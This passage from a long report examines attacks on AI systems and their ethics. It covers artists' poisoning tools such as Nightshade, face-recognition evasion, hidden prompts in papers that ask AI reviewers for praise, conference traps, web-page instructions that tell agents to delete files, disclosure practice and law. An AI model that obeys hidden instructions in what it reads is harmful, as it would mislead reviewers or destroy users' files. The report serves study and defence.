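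The amounts cannot be added together because one is the face value of invoices, another is an allegation by prosecutors, and a third depends on the price of a minor cryptocurrency. The established losses are small compared with those from ordinary online fraud, but they include only cases that somebody noticed, traced and made public.

Financial losses dominate the table, partly because thieves want money and partly because stealing it leaves records. The row for false beliefs is empty because they leave no such records. A reader who accepts a planted answer has lost no money to complain about, and may repeat the answer to friends without ever learning that it was false.

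The table also includes few bystanders, although the cost model in the second section suggests that operators have the least reason to protect them. The people in Shanghai appear only because prosecutors traced the invoices to stolen photographs. If the fraud had been smaller or the investigators less determined, that entry would be empty too.

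## Attacks made in protest, self-protection or for personal advantage

Many people who attack AI systems don't think of themselves as attackers. Artists alter their pictures so that image generators can't learn from them, protesters hide their faces from cameras, and some researchers have hidden requests for praise in papers that an AI might review. Some website owners leave instructions meant to confuse or damage any AI that visits. Their reasons range from serious grievances to self-interest, and they often use the same methods as fraudsters.

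### The case for attacking an unjust system

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that an engineer who protects a model takes sides, because the protection helps the people who run the model against the people it is used on. Its main example is face recognition. The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an engineer who trains it to recognise masked faces helps the police catch robbers and an authoritarian government find dissidents.

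Attacks can also expose wrongdoing. Someone who queries a face-recognition model may be able to work out whether its developer trained it on their photograph, and so whether they have grounds to sue. Copying a lender's secret model may be one of the few ways to check whether it takes race into account. A company that blocks such queries to prevent theft also keeps people from investigating it in these ways.

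Albert and colleagues also imagine an arms race between protesters and a state. Protesters wear masks, so the state improves its recognition of covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to printed glasses, and the state stops using faces and identifies people by their walk or their irises. The story is a warning to engineers who help the state, but it also counts against the protesters' tactics, since people who never hid end up under closer surveillance too. Each step is based on published research, though they name no government that has taken all of them.

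The argument shows that securing a system is not always good. It doesn't show that any particular attack is justified, because a camera that fails to detect dissidents will also fail to detect robbers. The paper proposes that sellers refuse to harden systems for governments that abuse them, but it acknowledges that voluntary rules of this kind have had limited success in the spyware industry.

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) asked why researchers build so few tools for resisting AI systems. They looked for the answer in the impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required in 2020. Of the 91 papers on attacks and defences they examined, 88 had a statement. In 62 of the statements, the writers treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and in only 11 did they clearly not. In 38 statements, the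 writers assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good. They rejected that view in 8 and gave no sign either way in 42. They discussed the ethics of doing the research in only five.

This is good evidence of what researchers write but weaker evidence of what they believe. Of the 88 statements, 58 mostly repeated their papers' conclusions, so many writers probably saw the statements as a formality. The four people who sorted the statements had also drawn up the categories, after reading some of the papers. But the result is plausible, because someone who works on self-driving cars has little reason to ask whether a robust model is bad, and may not notice that the same method would improve a police camera.

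### Artists who alter their pictures

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, let artists act directly against image generators. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze protects an artist's style by choosing a second style, moderately different from the artist's own, and making a copy of the picture in it. Glaze then changes the original slightly, so that a model detects features of the copy while people still see the original. A generator trained on the altered picture should learn the second style instead of the artist's.

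*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a data-poisoning attack intended to damage image generators. A generator may learn from billions of pictures, but far fewer of them show any one subject, so an attacker who wants to corrupt what the model learns about that subject has much less clean material to outweigh. In the laboratory, the damage also spread to related subjects and to the styles of named artists.

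According to The Week's *Nightshade*, project leader Ben Zhao compares Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, he says it gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". According to the website of LightShed, a project that defeats both Nightshade and Glaze, the two tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total.

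Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested whether Glaze and two similar tools protected the styles of ten artists from imitation. For each artist, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures, had it imitate the artist's style, and did the same with unprotected pictures. Paid workers then compared the imitations in pairs. They would choose the imitation made from protected art half of the time if the protection were useless, and almost never if it were perfect.

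Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to bypass it. The workers chose the imitation from protected art 30 percent of the time, while the original tests of Glaze implied at most 10 percent. The gap probably comes from small differences in how the two groups trained the generator, which artists cannot control. When the researchers first cleaned the pictures with an ordinary AI enlargement tool, the median rose to about 40 percent.

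For most artists, the best of four methods for getting around Glaze imitated their style as well as training on unprotected art did. This comparison favours the forger, because the best of four equally good pictures would beat a single picture about 80 percent of the time. A real forger can also make four attempts, though.

The judges were not artists. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. But many people who buy digital art aren't artists either, and an artist can lose a sale to an imitation that satisfies them.

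Glaze's makers responded with a version designed to resist these methods. It does not protect pictures that a forger has already saved, and the forger can keep those until a better cleaning method appears. Cleaning methods have since become easier to use. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed six kinds of protection by asking general-purpose image models, in plain words, to clean up the picture (*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*). They also tried and failed to design protections against this. Their test on artistic style used a tool called Mist, so it is only indirect evidence about Glaze.

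Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade directly in *LightShed*. Their detector recognised 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones by mistake. If a developer discards the flagged pictures, the artists' work is left out, as they wanted. But LightShed can also remove the poison, which lets a developer use the art anyway.

Protection also varies greatly between pictures. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six other methods to 300 artworks and counted how many reached a level at which about half of the imitations were useless, which still leaves a forger with the other half. When every picture got the same treatment, about 18 percent fell short on two measures of style, as did nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. As a partial remedy, Kang and colleagues offer a program that predicts how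 well a picture will be protected and warns the artist before they post it. But few artworks reached the level under any treatment when the forger cleaned the pictures thoroughly.

One of the artists, Zakuga, told Scientific American that protecting a single image can take hours and that the changes are sometimes visible, which she called a "necessary sacrifice". Hönig and colleagues consider false confidence a worse problem, since artists who trust the tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. No public report appears to show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator, but companies seldom report attacks, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

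### Hiding from cameras

People can try to escape face recognition before a company collects their photographs or when they pass a camera. Altering photographs before posting them has the same weakness as Glaze, because the company can keep a photograph and try a better model on it later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reached this conclusion in a 2021 study, which Hönig and colleagues cite. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both studies, so the studies are not independent, but the reasoning is simple and hard to fault.

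This problem matters less for a narrower use that Albert and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper. A photographer alters pictures of a protest so that software doesn't automatically pick out the faces. That may be enough to keep people out of a routine search, though not to protect them from an investigator who has singled out the picture.

Most of the evidence that people can hide from a live camera comes from laboratory work, such as the printed glasses mentioned in the first section. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) argue in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that dissidents in a totalitarian state should be able to use such glasses, but they report no case of anyone doing so successfully. It would probably be difficult for the same reason that hiding a road sign is, because the pattern has to fool every camera the wearer passes. One match may be enough for an arrest, and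 the police can run stored footage through a newer model later, so a wearer who wrongly trusts the glasses could go to prison.

A pattern that defeats face recognition would help people with worse motives, such as stalkers, as much as it would help dissidents. The man with the wigs was also allegedly evading face recognition.

Number-plate readers raise the same conflict more sharply. A driver who makes his plate unreadable to cameras may object to the police keeping records of everyone's movements, but he also avoids tolls and speeding fines, and a witness's footage may not identify him after a crash. If a plate reader mistakes the altered plate for another valid number, the owner of that number is charged for his tolls and fines.

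### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had used white or tiny print to hide instructions to AI reviewers in papers posted online. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and found 18 such papers, all on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. Ten asked for a positive review, and three contained a detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because an author can hide an instruction in the copy sent for review and remove it from the public one.

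Some authors apologised, while others said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, whereas every instruction he found favoured the author. He is more cautious about motives, since the wording was often identical and many authors may have copied it without much thought.

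The instructions may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of the real ones on a language model. The model gave the paper a very high rating with or without them, and it mentioned weaknesses despite an instruction to leave them out. In Lin's own test, they made no difference when the reviewer had asked the model for critical comments. Instructions designed for experiments have had more effect, and Lin cites one study in which they raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a subtler way to influence an AI reviewer, which a rule against hidden text would not stop. In one experiment, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average.

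Conferences reacted quickly. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, said in a 2025 statement that hiding a request for a favourable review is misconduct even if the reviewer was forbidden to use AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). It compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes how a major conference rejected a paper for containing a hidden instruction, although its rules did not explicitly ban such instructions. One author had added the instruction without asking the co-authors, who were fine with it when they learned of the rejection.

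The organisers then adopted the technique themselves. For its 2026 conference, ICML hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told an AI to include two particular phrases in the review. It drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer working without AI was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. These made up about 1 percent of all reviews, but the rate among people who had agreed not to use AI must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of it. The method mainly caught people who gave an AI the whole paper and copied its answer into their review.

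ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for each one had broken the promise. This reviewer was usually an author who reviews in return for submitting. The rejections also affected any co-authors, even those who did not know how their colleague wrote reviews.

NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers later in 2026, and at least one reviewer blamed the authors for them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to another file format. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added the text. He reversed his decision after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading about the practice online. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but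 reviewers who didn't ask might still have done so.

### Website owners and their AI visitors

A site's owner may object to companies that copy its text for training, or to agents that read its pages without showing anyone the advertisements. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had written most of the hidden instructions on the web and that models seldom obeyed them. If a model did obey, the effects would vary widely from one instruction to another.

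One website owner might post an instruction for AI systems to leave, and another might post one telling them to delete the files on the computer they are using. Both owners might describe their instruction as a way to keep AI out. An agent that obeys the first closes the page, and its user can still visit the site in person, but obeying the second may destroy the user's work.

The second instruction also doesn't affect the company that the owner is angry with. A crawler that collects training text copies the page without carrying out commands written on it. The program most likely to carry them out is an agent with access to somebody's files, perhaps one that a student has asked to compare a few articles. The owner cannot see who is using the agent or what is on that person's computer.

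Many instructions fall between these two, such as a request to answer with random numbers. The user gets nonsense and will usually notice. A false but believable answer would be worse, because the user might act on it.

American law may also treat the two owners differently. In their 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, could plausibly cover poisoned data and altered images if a court accepts that they are "code" that someone knowingly transmitted to cause damage. A command to delete files fits that description much better than a request to leave. Nightshade is harder to classify because the artist posts a picture on her own page and the developer takes it from there. Siva Kumar and colleagues were writing before all of these cases, and they stress how uncertain the law was.

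### Four questions about each attack

An attacker with a real grievance can still harm the wrong person. Four questions help to distinguish the cases: whether the target is responsible for the wrong, whether the harm is in proportion to that wrong, whether it can spread to others, and whether anyone can undo it. The answers in the table are judgments made on the assumption that the attack works.

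| Attack | Target responsible? | In proportion? | Can it spread? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Yes, if someone is copying the style without permission | Yes, the imitation fails | Very little | Yes, the forger can use other pictures |
| Nightshade | Only some developers | Unclear, because many artists' poison adds up | Yes, to everyone who uses the model | Only by cleaning the data and retraining |
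| Hiding a face from a camera | Depends on who runs the camera | Usually | Seldom, unless the camera picks out somebody else | Yes, for later pictures |
| Hidden request for praise | No, rival authors bear the cost | No | Yes, to readers who trust the paper | Partly, if someone notices |
| A conference's hidden trap | The reviewer is, the co-authors may not be | Disputed | Yes, to authors whom a reviewer wrongly blames | Partly, authors can submit elsewhere |
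| Notice asking AI to leave | Often not, but very little is at stake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Command to delete files | Usually not | No | Yes, to every agent that reads the page | Only if the user has a backup |

The comparison with hot sauce in a stolen lunch suits Glaze fairly well, since the person who takes the picture gets the bad result. It suits Nightshade less well, because the harm also reaches the model's many users, most of whom don't know where the training images came from. It doesn't suit a hidden request for praise, because a reviewer who breaks the rules gets a finished review for no effort, while an honest author may lose a place at the conference.

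The trap defence is even weaker when a conference officially uses AI review. Lin reports that AAAI, another AI conference, now gives every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. An author who hides an instruction in a paper there is manipulating a system the conference chose to use, so there is no rule-breaking reviewer to catch.

The answers to these questions depend on who is hiding from the camera. A dissident avoiding a secret police force and a thief avoiding a shop's camera may wear the same glasses, so the questions apply to each use of the glasses, not to the glasses themselves. Hidden text also has to be judged by its use. ICML's trap and the authors' requests for praise both rely on an AI obeying a sentence that people can't see, but ICML's use is easier to justify because its instruction gave no paper an advantage and its reviewers had agreed to the rule.

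Nightshade is the hardest to judge of the four tools for artists and owners, because its effects depend on who collects the picture. A large company that ignored the artist's wishes has the resources to run a detector like LightShed, while a student who trains a small model on a public archive probably won't run one and is more likely to end up with a damaged model. An artist who regrets this can post clean versions of her pictures, but she can't take back the poisoned copies other people have already saved.

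## How researchers test live systems and report what they find

Security researchers use many of the same techniques as fraudsters and protesters, but they want to find flaws before someone exploits them. Their tests can still hurt people who never agreed to take part, and publishing a flaw early can help criminals exploit it before the system's maker finds a fix.

### Tests that could reach strangers

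A researcher who sticks a pattern on a public stop sign can't choose which drivers pass it. Anyone on X may read a false answer that Grok gives during a test, and deleting the post doesn't delete other people's screenshots. A researcher can often replace such a test with a safer one, but usually learns less from it:

| Live test | Who could be hurt | Safer substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
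|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign on a public road | Drivers and pedestrians | Closed track or private site | Traffic and normal speeds |
| Altered picture on a social network | Readers who trust the AI's answer | Restricted test account | Questions in strangers' own words |
| Malicious email attachment | The recipient | Two accounts that the researcher owns | Recipients' reactions |
| Extracting personal data from a model | People in the training data | Planted fake records | Real records, which may differ |
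| Payment instruction on a web page | Users whose agents obey it | Sandbox with no real money | Banks' fraud checks |

Researchers can test whether a model leaks its training data by adding invented records, known as canaries, to that data and then trying to extract them. If the model outputs an invented phone number, the attack has worked without violating anyone's privacy. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment of this kind as a good example of avoiding harm. The method requires control over some of the training data, so an outsider can't easily use it on a finished commercial model.

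Some questions can only be answered by studying a live system. Lent and colleagues describe a study that scanned web traffic to see how the war had affected Ukraine's critical infrastructure. A careless scan could have disrupted services that civilians needed. The researchers made sure that traffic kept flowing, let people opt out, protected any sensitive data they recovered, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing.

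By convention, cybersecurity researchers ask permission before they test a service that runs on someone else's computers, but not before they take apart a program on their own machines. Either case can apply to a language model. Researchers can download an open model and attack it on their own computers, but any attack on ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

### Tests on the researchers' friends

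Attacks on cameras often need human test subjects. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, examined seven papers about caps, glasses, shirts and patches meant to fool face recognition or hide the wearer from software that detects people. Two attacks had one test subject each, four had three, five, five and ten, and the number for the seventh is unknown. The subjects were often the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues. Four papers gave no information about the subjects' age, gender or race, and only one gave all three.

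Samples this small can't show how reliable a disguise is. If a shirt failed for one wearer in four, a test on one random person would miss the problem 75 percent of the time, and a test on ten would miss it 6 percent of the time. Colleagues are also more alike than random people, so a group of them may not include anyone whose height, build or skin colour causes a problem.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or ethics committee approval. The researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, or may not have thought of themselves and their friends as research subjects. Albert and colleagues don't accept this as an excuse when a paper makes general claims about real-world use. Most of the papers also showed people's faces unblurred, and a subject who had not agreed to that would have had trouble withdrawing the picture later.

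Only one paper discussed possible harm to subjects. It described a cap that shone infrared light at the wearer's face, and the researchers said they had not recruited many volunteers because of the medical risk. Limiting recruitment was responsible, but it meant their results came from one person. The website Boing Boing nevertheless reported that infrared light could make face-recognition software conclude that "anyone is anyone else".

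Albert and colleagues chose the seven papers partly for their wide press coverage, so the papers may not be typical of the field. But they are the ones people outside the field are likely to act on. Activists had already approached several of the critics about using such methods in dangerous situations.

The paper recommends testing with more varied subjects, including the people authorities watch most closely, and filming them from several angles. This is risky because a collection of photographs of dissidents in disguise would be valuable to the police they are avoiding. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced researchers could harm such people while trying to include them, and hope ethics committees will prevent it.

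### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to report a flaw in ordinary software. It has five steps:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw and records how to reproduce it and which versions have it.
2. She sends the details privately to the maker, often through a form or a "bug bounty" programme that pays for useful reports.
3. They agree on a date for publication. Lent and colleagues recommend giving at least 60 to 90 days' notice.
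4. The maker reproduces the flaw, repairs it and sends out the repair.
5. The researcher, the maker or both publish the flaw, along with advice for users.

If the maker has gone out of business or doesn't answer, the researcher can report the flaw to a computer emergency response team (CERT), an organisation that helps handle such reports.

The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of the widely used flaws within a day of disclosure. Few companies can install a fix on all their computers that quickly.

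Lent and colleagues also borrow a dilemma that shows what can happen when researchers skip these steps. A software company's employee is reviewing an anonymous conference paper that reveals a serious flaw in the company's product. Warning her employer would break the confidentiality of peer review, but keeping quiet would leave the product's users exposed. She would not face this choice if the researchers had told the company before submitting the paper.

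Coordinated disclosure can work for AI systems. Researchers in a 2024 study found a way to steal part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had reduced the risk. OpenAI could respond quickly because the attack relied on information its service revealed to customers, and the company could change what the service revealed without retraining the model.

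### No patch, many owners, no address

A flaw in the model itself is harder to repair, because no single line of code causes it. Lent and colleagues compare the problem to the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. The dataset's creators took it offline, but models already trained on it didn't change, so their developers had to retrain them at great expense or accept the risk. When a developer can't promise a repair in 90 days, or at all, delaying publication loses much of its purpose, though it still gives the developer time to add a warning, limit what an agent can do or prepare staff for complaints.

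Several companies may also share the flaw, because an attack built on one model often works on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when both companies' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher therefore has to contact every company, and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

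Researchers can also have difficulty finding out where to report a flaw. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or were unsure which one to use. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36 percent of 264 AI vendors had no public way to report a flaw and that only 18 percent mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies.

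Reporting is much easier when the flaw is in a single research project. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences. They contacted the researchers behind each one before submitting the paper, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attack worked.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. The reporter fills in one form with as few as six required answers, chooses recipients from dozens of companies and agencies, and sends the report to all the chosen recipients at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. The tool could save a lot of time, but nobody has yet measured whether companies fix more flaws because of it. A report sent to twenty recipients is also more likely to leak than a report sent to one company, and a leak matters most when none of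 the recipients has a fix.

### Eighty papers and no reported notice

To check how often researchers follow these practices, Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Thirty-six percent had no usable code, because the researchers had released none, the link was broken or the online folder was empty. Without code, defenders take longer to check whether an attack affects their own systems.

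The disclosure result covers only what researchers reported in their papers. Some may have told a company privately and not mentioned it. But if even 4 percent of all such papers reported disclosure, a random sample of 80 would contain at least one of them about 96 percent of the time, so reporting it must have been rare.

It is also often unclear whom the researchers should have told. Many attacked models they had trained themselves, or BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that anyone can download. Google and Meta still distribute official versions, but notifying either company wouldn't reach everyone who had built a product on a downloaded copy. Lent and colleagues recommend trying anyway, for example by posting a notice on the model's download page. They most strongly criticize papers that attacked newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, because those papers didn't mention disclosure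 either.

Company rules may be one reason researchers choose models they can download. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing works, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers who run a model on their own computers don't risk having an account suspended. If they avoid commercial products for this reason, their tests may miss the systems that most people use.

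### A notice to one company out of six

Zhang and colleagues got commercial assistants to misread slightly altered pictures. They report that they described their findings to xAI through its public security channel on February 3, 2026, and offered to wait two months before publishing, but got no reply. They chose xAI because Grok's public answers on X were the most prominent use of any system they had fooled.

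Two months is at the short end of the usual range, but xAI had more time in practice because the paper appeared in May. By then, the company could have acknowledged the report and added a warning to Grok's answers about safety, though it couldn't have made Grok immune to altered pictures, since nobody knows how to do that. The researchers didn't have to wait indefinitely for xAI to reply, but they could also have asked a CERT to contact the company, a step the paper doesn't mention.

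A bigger weakness is that the paper mentions notifying only xAI, although the researchers tested models from six companies. They may have told the others without saying so. If they didn't, OpenAI first learned from a public paper that its model had called a dangerous acne drug safe in pregnancy. OpenAI would not have been hard to reach, since it invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith" on its security page. Piao and colleagues also list Google, Meta and Anthropic among the vendors that most actively encourage reports about AI.

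Zhang and colleagues argue that these weaknesses probably exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that openness is needed to get defences built. Their methods were already public, so waiting would have kept little from a skilled attacker. They had good reason not to delay publication for long, but they should still have emailed the five companies they left out, which would have taken an afternoon.

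### Why companies turn some reports away

A researcher who does write to every company may find that some of their policies exclude her type of attack. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 4 included adversarial examples and 1 excluded them, 10 included prompt injection and 4 excluded it, and 6 included data poisoning and 1 excluded it. Only 3 included jailbreaks, while 8 excluded them. These numbers are small because most policies don't mention AI attacks.

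The companies give several reasons for their exclusions. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the user's own session, and partly because it may be impossible to prevent them all. OpenAI mentions problems it can't fix directly, and Meta mentions results that nobody can reproduce consistently. GitHub accepts some low risks in exchange for a more usable product. Amazon treats some false or unwanted answers as a responsible-use issue with no clear effect on security.

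Google's point about the user's own session is convincing when someone jailbreaks a chatbot for private use. It doesn't apply to a hidden instruction in a web page or an altered picture on X, because the victim is someone other than the attacker. Researchers can address Meta's objection by repeating an attack many times and reporting how often it worked. A flaw that OpenAI can't repair may not deserve a bounty, but the company could still want to know about it. Google partly accepts this and sends some abuse reports to a separate channel.

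Companies also have a reason to ban such tests in their terms of use. A criminal trying to get past a safeguard and a researcher testing it may type identical text. The company sees only the text and the account, so criminals could easily exploit an exemption for anyone who claimed to be a researcher.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. A researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from her own account has probably broken the company's terms, but it is less clear that she has broken this law. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that some courts had treated a breach of terms as exceeding authorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but did not decide whether written terms can limit access or only technical barriers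 can. Siva Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the Act's ban on sending harmful "code" could cover stickers on a stop sign, because the Act could treat a self-driving car as a computer.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Lent and colleagues point out that the policy is a guideline for prosecutors, not a statute, so some research may still be illegal even though nobody prosecutes it. The policy also may not cover tests of whether a chatbot gives racist answers, because it refers to security flaws.

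The policy also does not stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that a developer could sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or under copyright law's restrictions on getting around technical locks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

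British law is stricter as written. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers unauthorised access to computer material and has no specific defence for good-faith research. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the Act effectively criminalises much of what security professionals could do. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a review of whether to add such a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government included reform of the Act in its planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents security companies and others who want the change, called this a "genuine turning point". But Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence researchers had hoped for. The reform does not appear to have become law by late 2026.

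The European Union largely leaves its member states to decide whether researchers may test systems without permission. A 2013 directive requires them to punish intentional access "without right", at least when someone gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each country to appoint a team to coordinate reports of flaws, and encourages but does not require governments to protect researchers from prosecution. Belgium has gone further, and since 2023 its law has allowed people to look for flaws without the owner's permission if they follow strict rules, which include reporting promptly and taking no more data than they need. The same test of a chatbot could therefore be lawful in Belgium but legally risky in another member state.

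### Promises not to sue or suspend

Companies can protect good-faith researchers without waiting for new laws. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises that companies could make. Under a "legal safe harbour", the company treats the research as authorised and agrees not to sue. Under a "technical safe harbour", it tries not to suspend researchers' accounts and gives them a transparent appeal if it does. In return, researchers test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

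A company could object that criminals would claim the same protection. One proposal is for universities or non-profit groups to vet researchers and give them traceable access, with each organisation responsible for any misuse by its own people. This would work only if companies accepted organisations that criticise them as well as friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues also insist that a company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

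OpenAI extended its legal promise to cover research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise for AI testing that any organisation can adopt. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18 percent of the others. That works out at roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five.

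How well a promise protects researchers depends on its wording. IBM (2025) protects research designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". The Justice Department's definition doesn't single out the company's own interests. A researcher whose findings would embarrass IBM may not know whether embarrassment counts as harm, and would be wise to ask before starting.

No company can promise immunity from criminal law, and this matters most for tests of image generators. In some countries it is a crime to produce or possess certain images, such as those of child sexual abuse, even as evidence of a flaw. In their 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on such material. Their own form begins with a question about it and directs the user to the proper authorities, so that nobody submits illegal images through the form.

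A company also can't waive other people's right to sue. If xAI promised to protect testers, that promise wouldn't shield a researcher from a lawsuit if their test post led a stranger to eat a death cap mushroom.

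## Should attack methods be published?

Few people object when a researcher privately tells a company about a flaw. Publishing the attack method is much more controversial, because criminals can learn it from the same paper as defenders.

People who favor publishing usually argue that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders gain more from the knowledge than attackers do, and that secrecy gives people false confidence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, show that AI researchers borrowed these arguments from an older debate about software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and used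 the same three arguments to justify publishing the code for building it.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the premises often hold for ordinary software but less often for AI. They were writing about people who use AI to harm others, for example by faking a voice on the telephone, not about attacks on AI systems. An altered picture falls between ordinary software attacks and the misuse of AI, since it exploits a computer program but nobody can fix the weakness with a few lines of code. Their questions still apply to altered pictures, though the answers may differ.

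### What attackers could find without help

Publishing an attack method helps attackers only if they can use it and would not otherwise have learned it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that it most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply a method but not to discover it. Most petty criminals can't follow a published method, and a well-funded government agency may not need it.

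The number of people a publication enables to attack a system depends on what the researchers release. Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack a certain system. Ten could work out the attack themselves, 50 could build it from a paper, and 400 could run finished code. Publishing the paper alone enables 40 more people to attack, while publishing the code enables 390 more. The numbers are invented, but they show why "a determined attacker would find it anyway" is a poor defence of releasing code. The argument applies only to the ten people who could work out the attack themselves.

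Publication probably helps attackers least when an attack takes little skill. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies models that keep a running summary of a text and cannot look back at earlier words. Certain short phrases overwrite much of that summary, so the model can no longer use what it has just read. An attacker can write some of these phrases in plain English without access to the model's internals. An ordinary chatbot user could stumble on one, so publication probably gives attackers little extra help.

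Researchers also argue that another group would soon have published the same method, or that their own paper adds only a little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If 20 papers each cut the remaining work needed for an attack by 10 percent, every team can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the papers cut the work by 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

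### What defenders can do with the knowledge

A software company can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The published attack then works only on computers that haven't been updated. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when locksmiths accused a researcher of being irresponsible for publishing a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

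Researchers have studied attacks that use altered images since 2013 but have found no general defence, and by 2025 they had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). The main objection to publishing these attacks is therefore that they stay usable for years while defenders have no fix to install.

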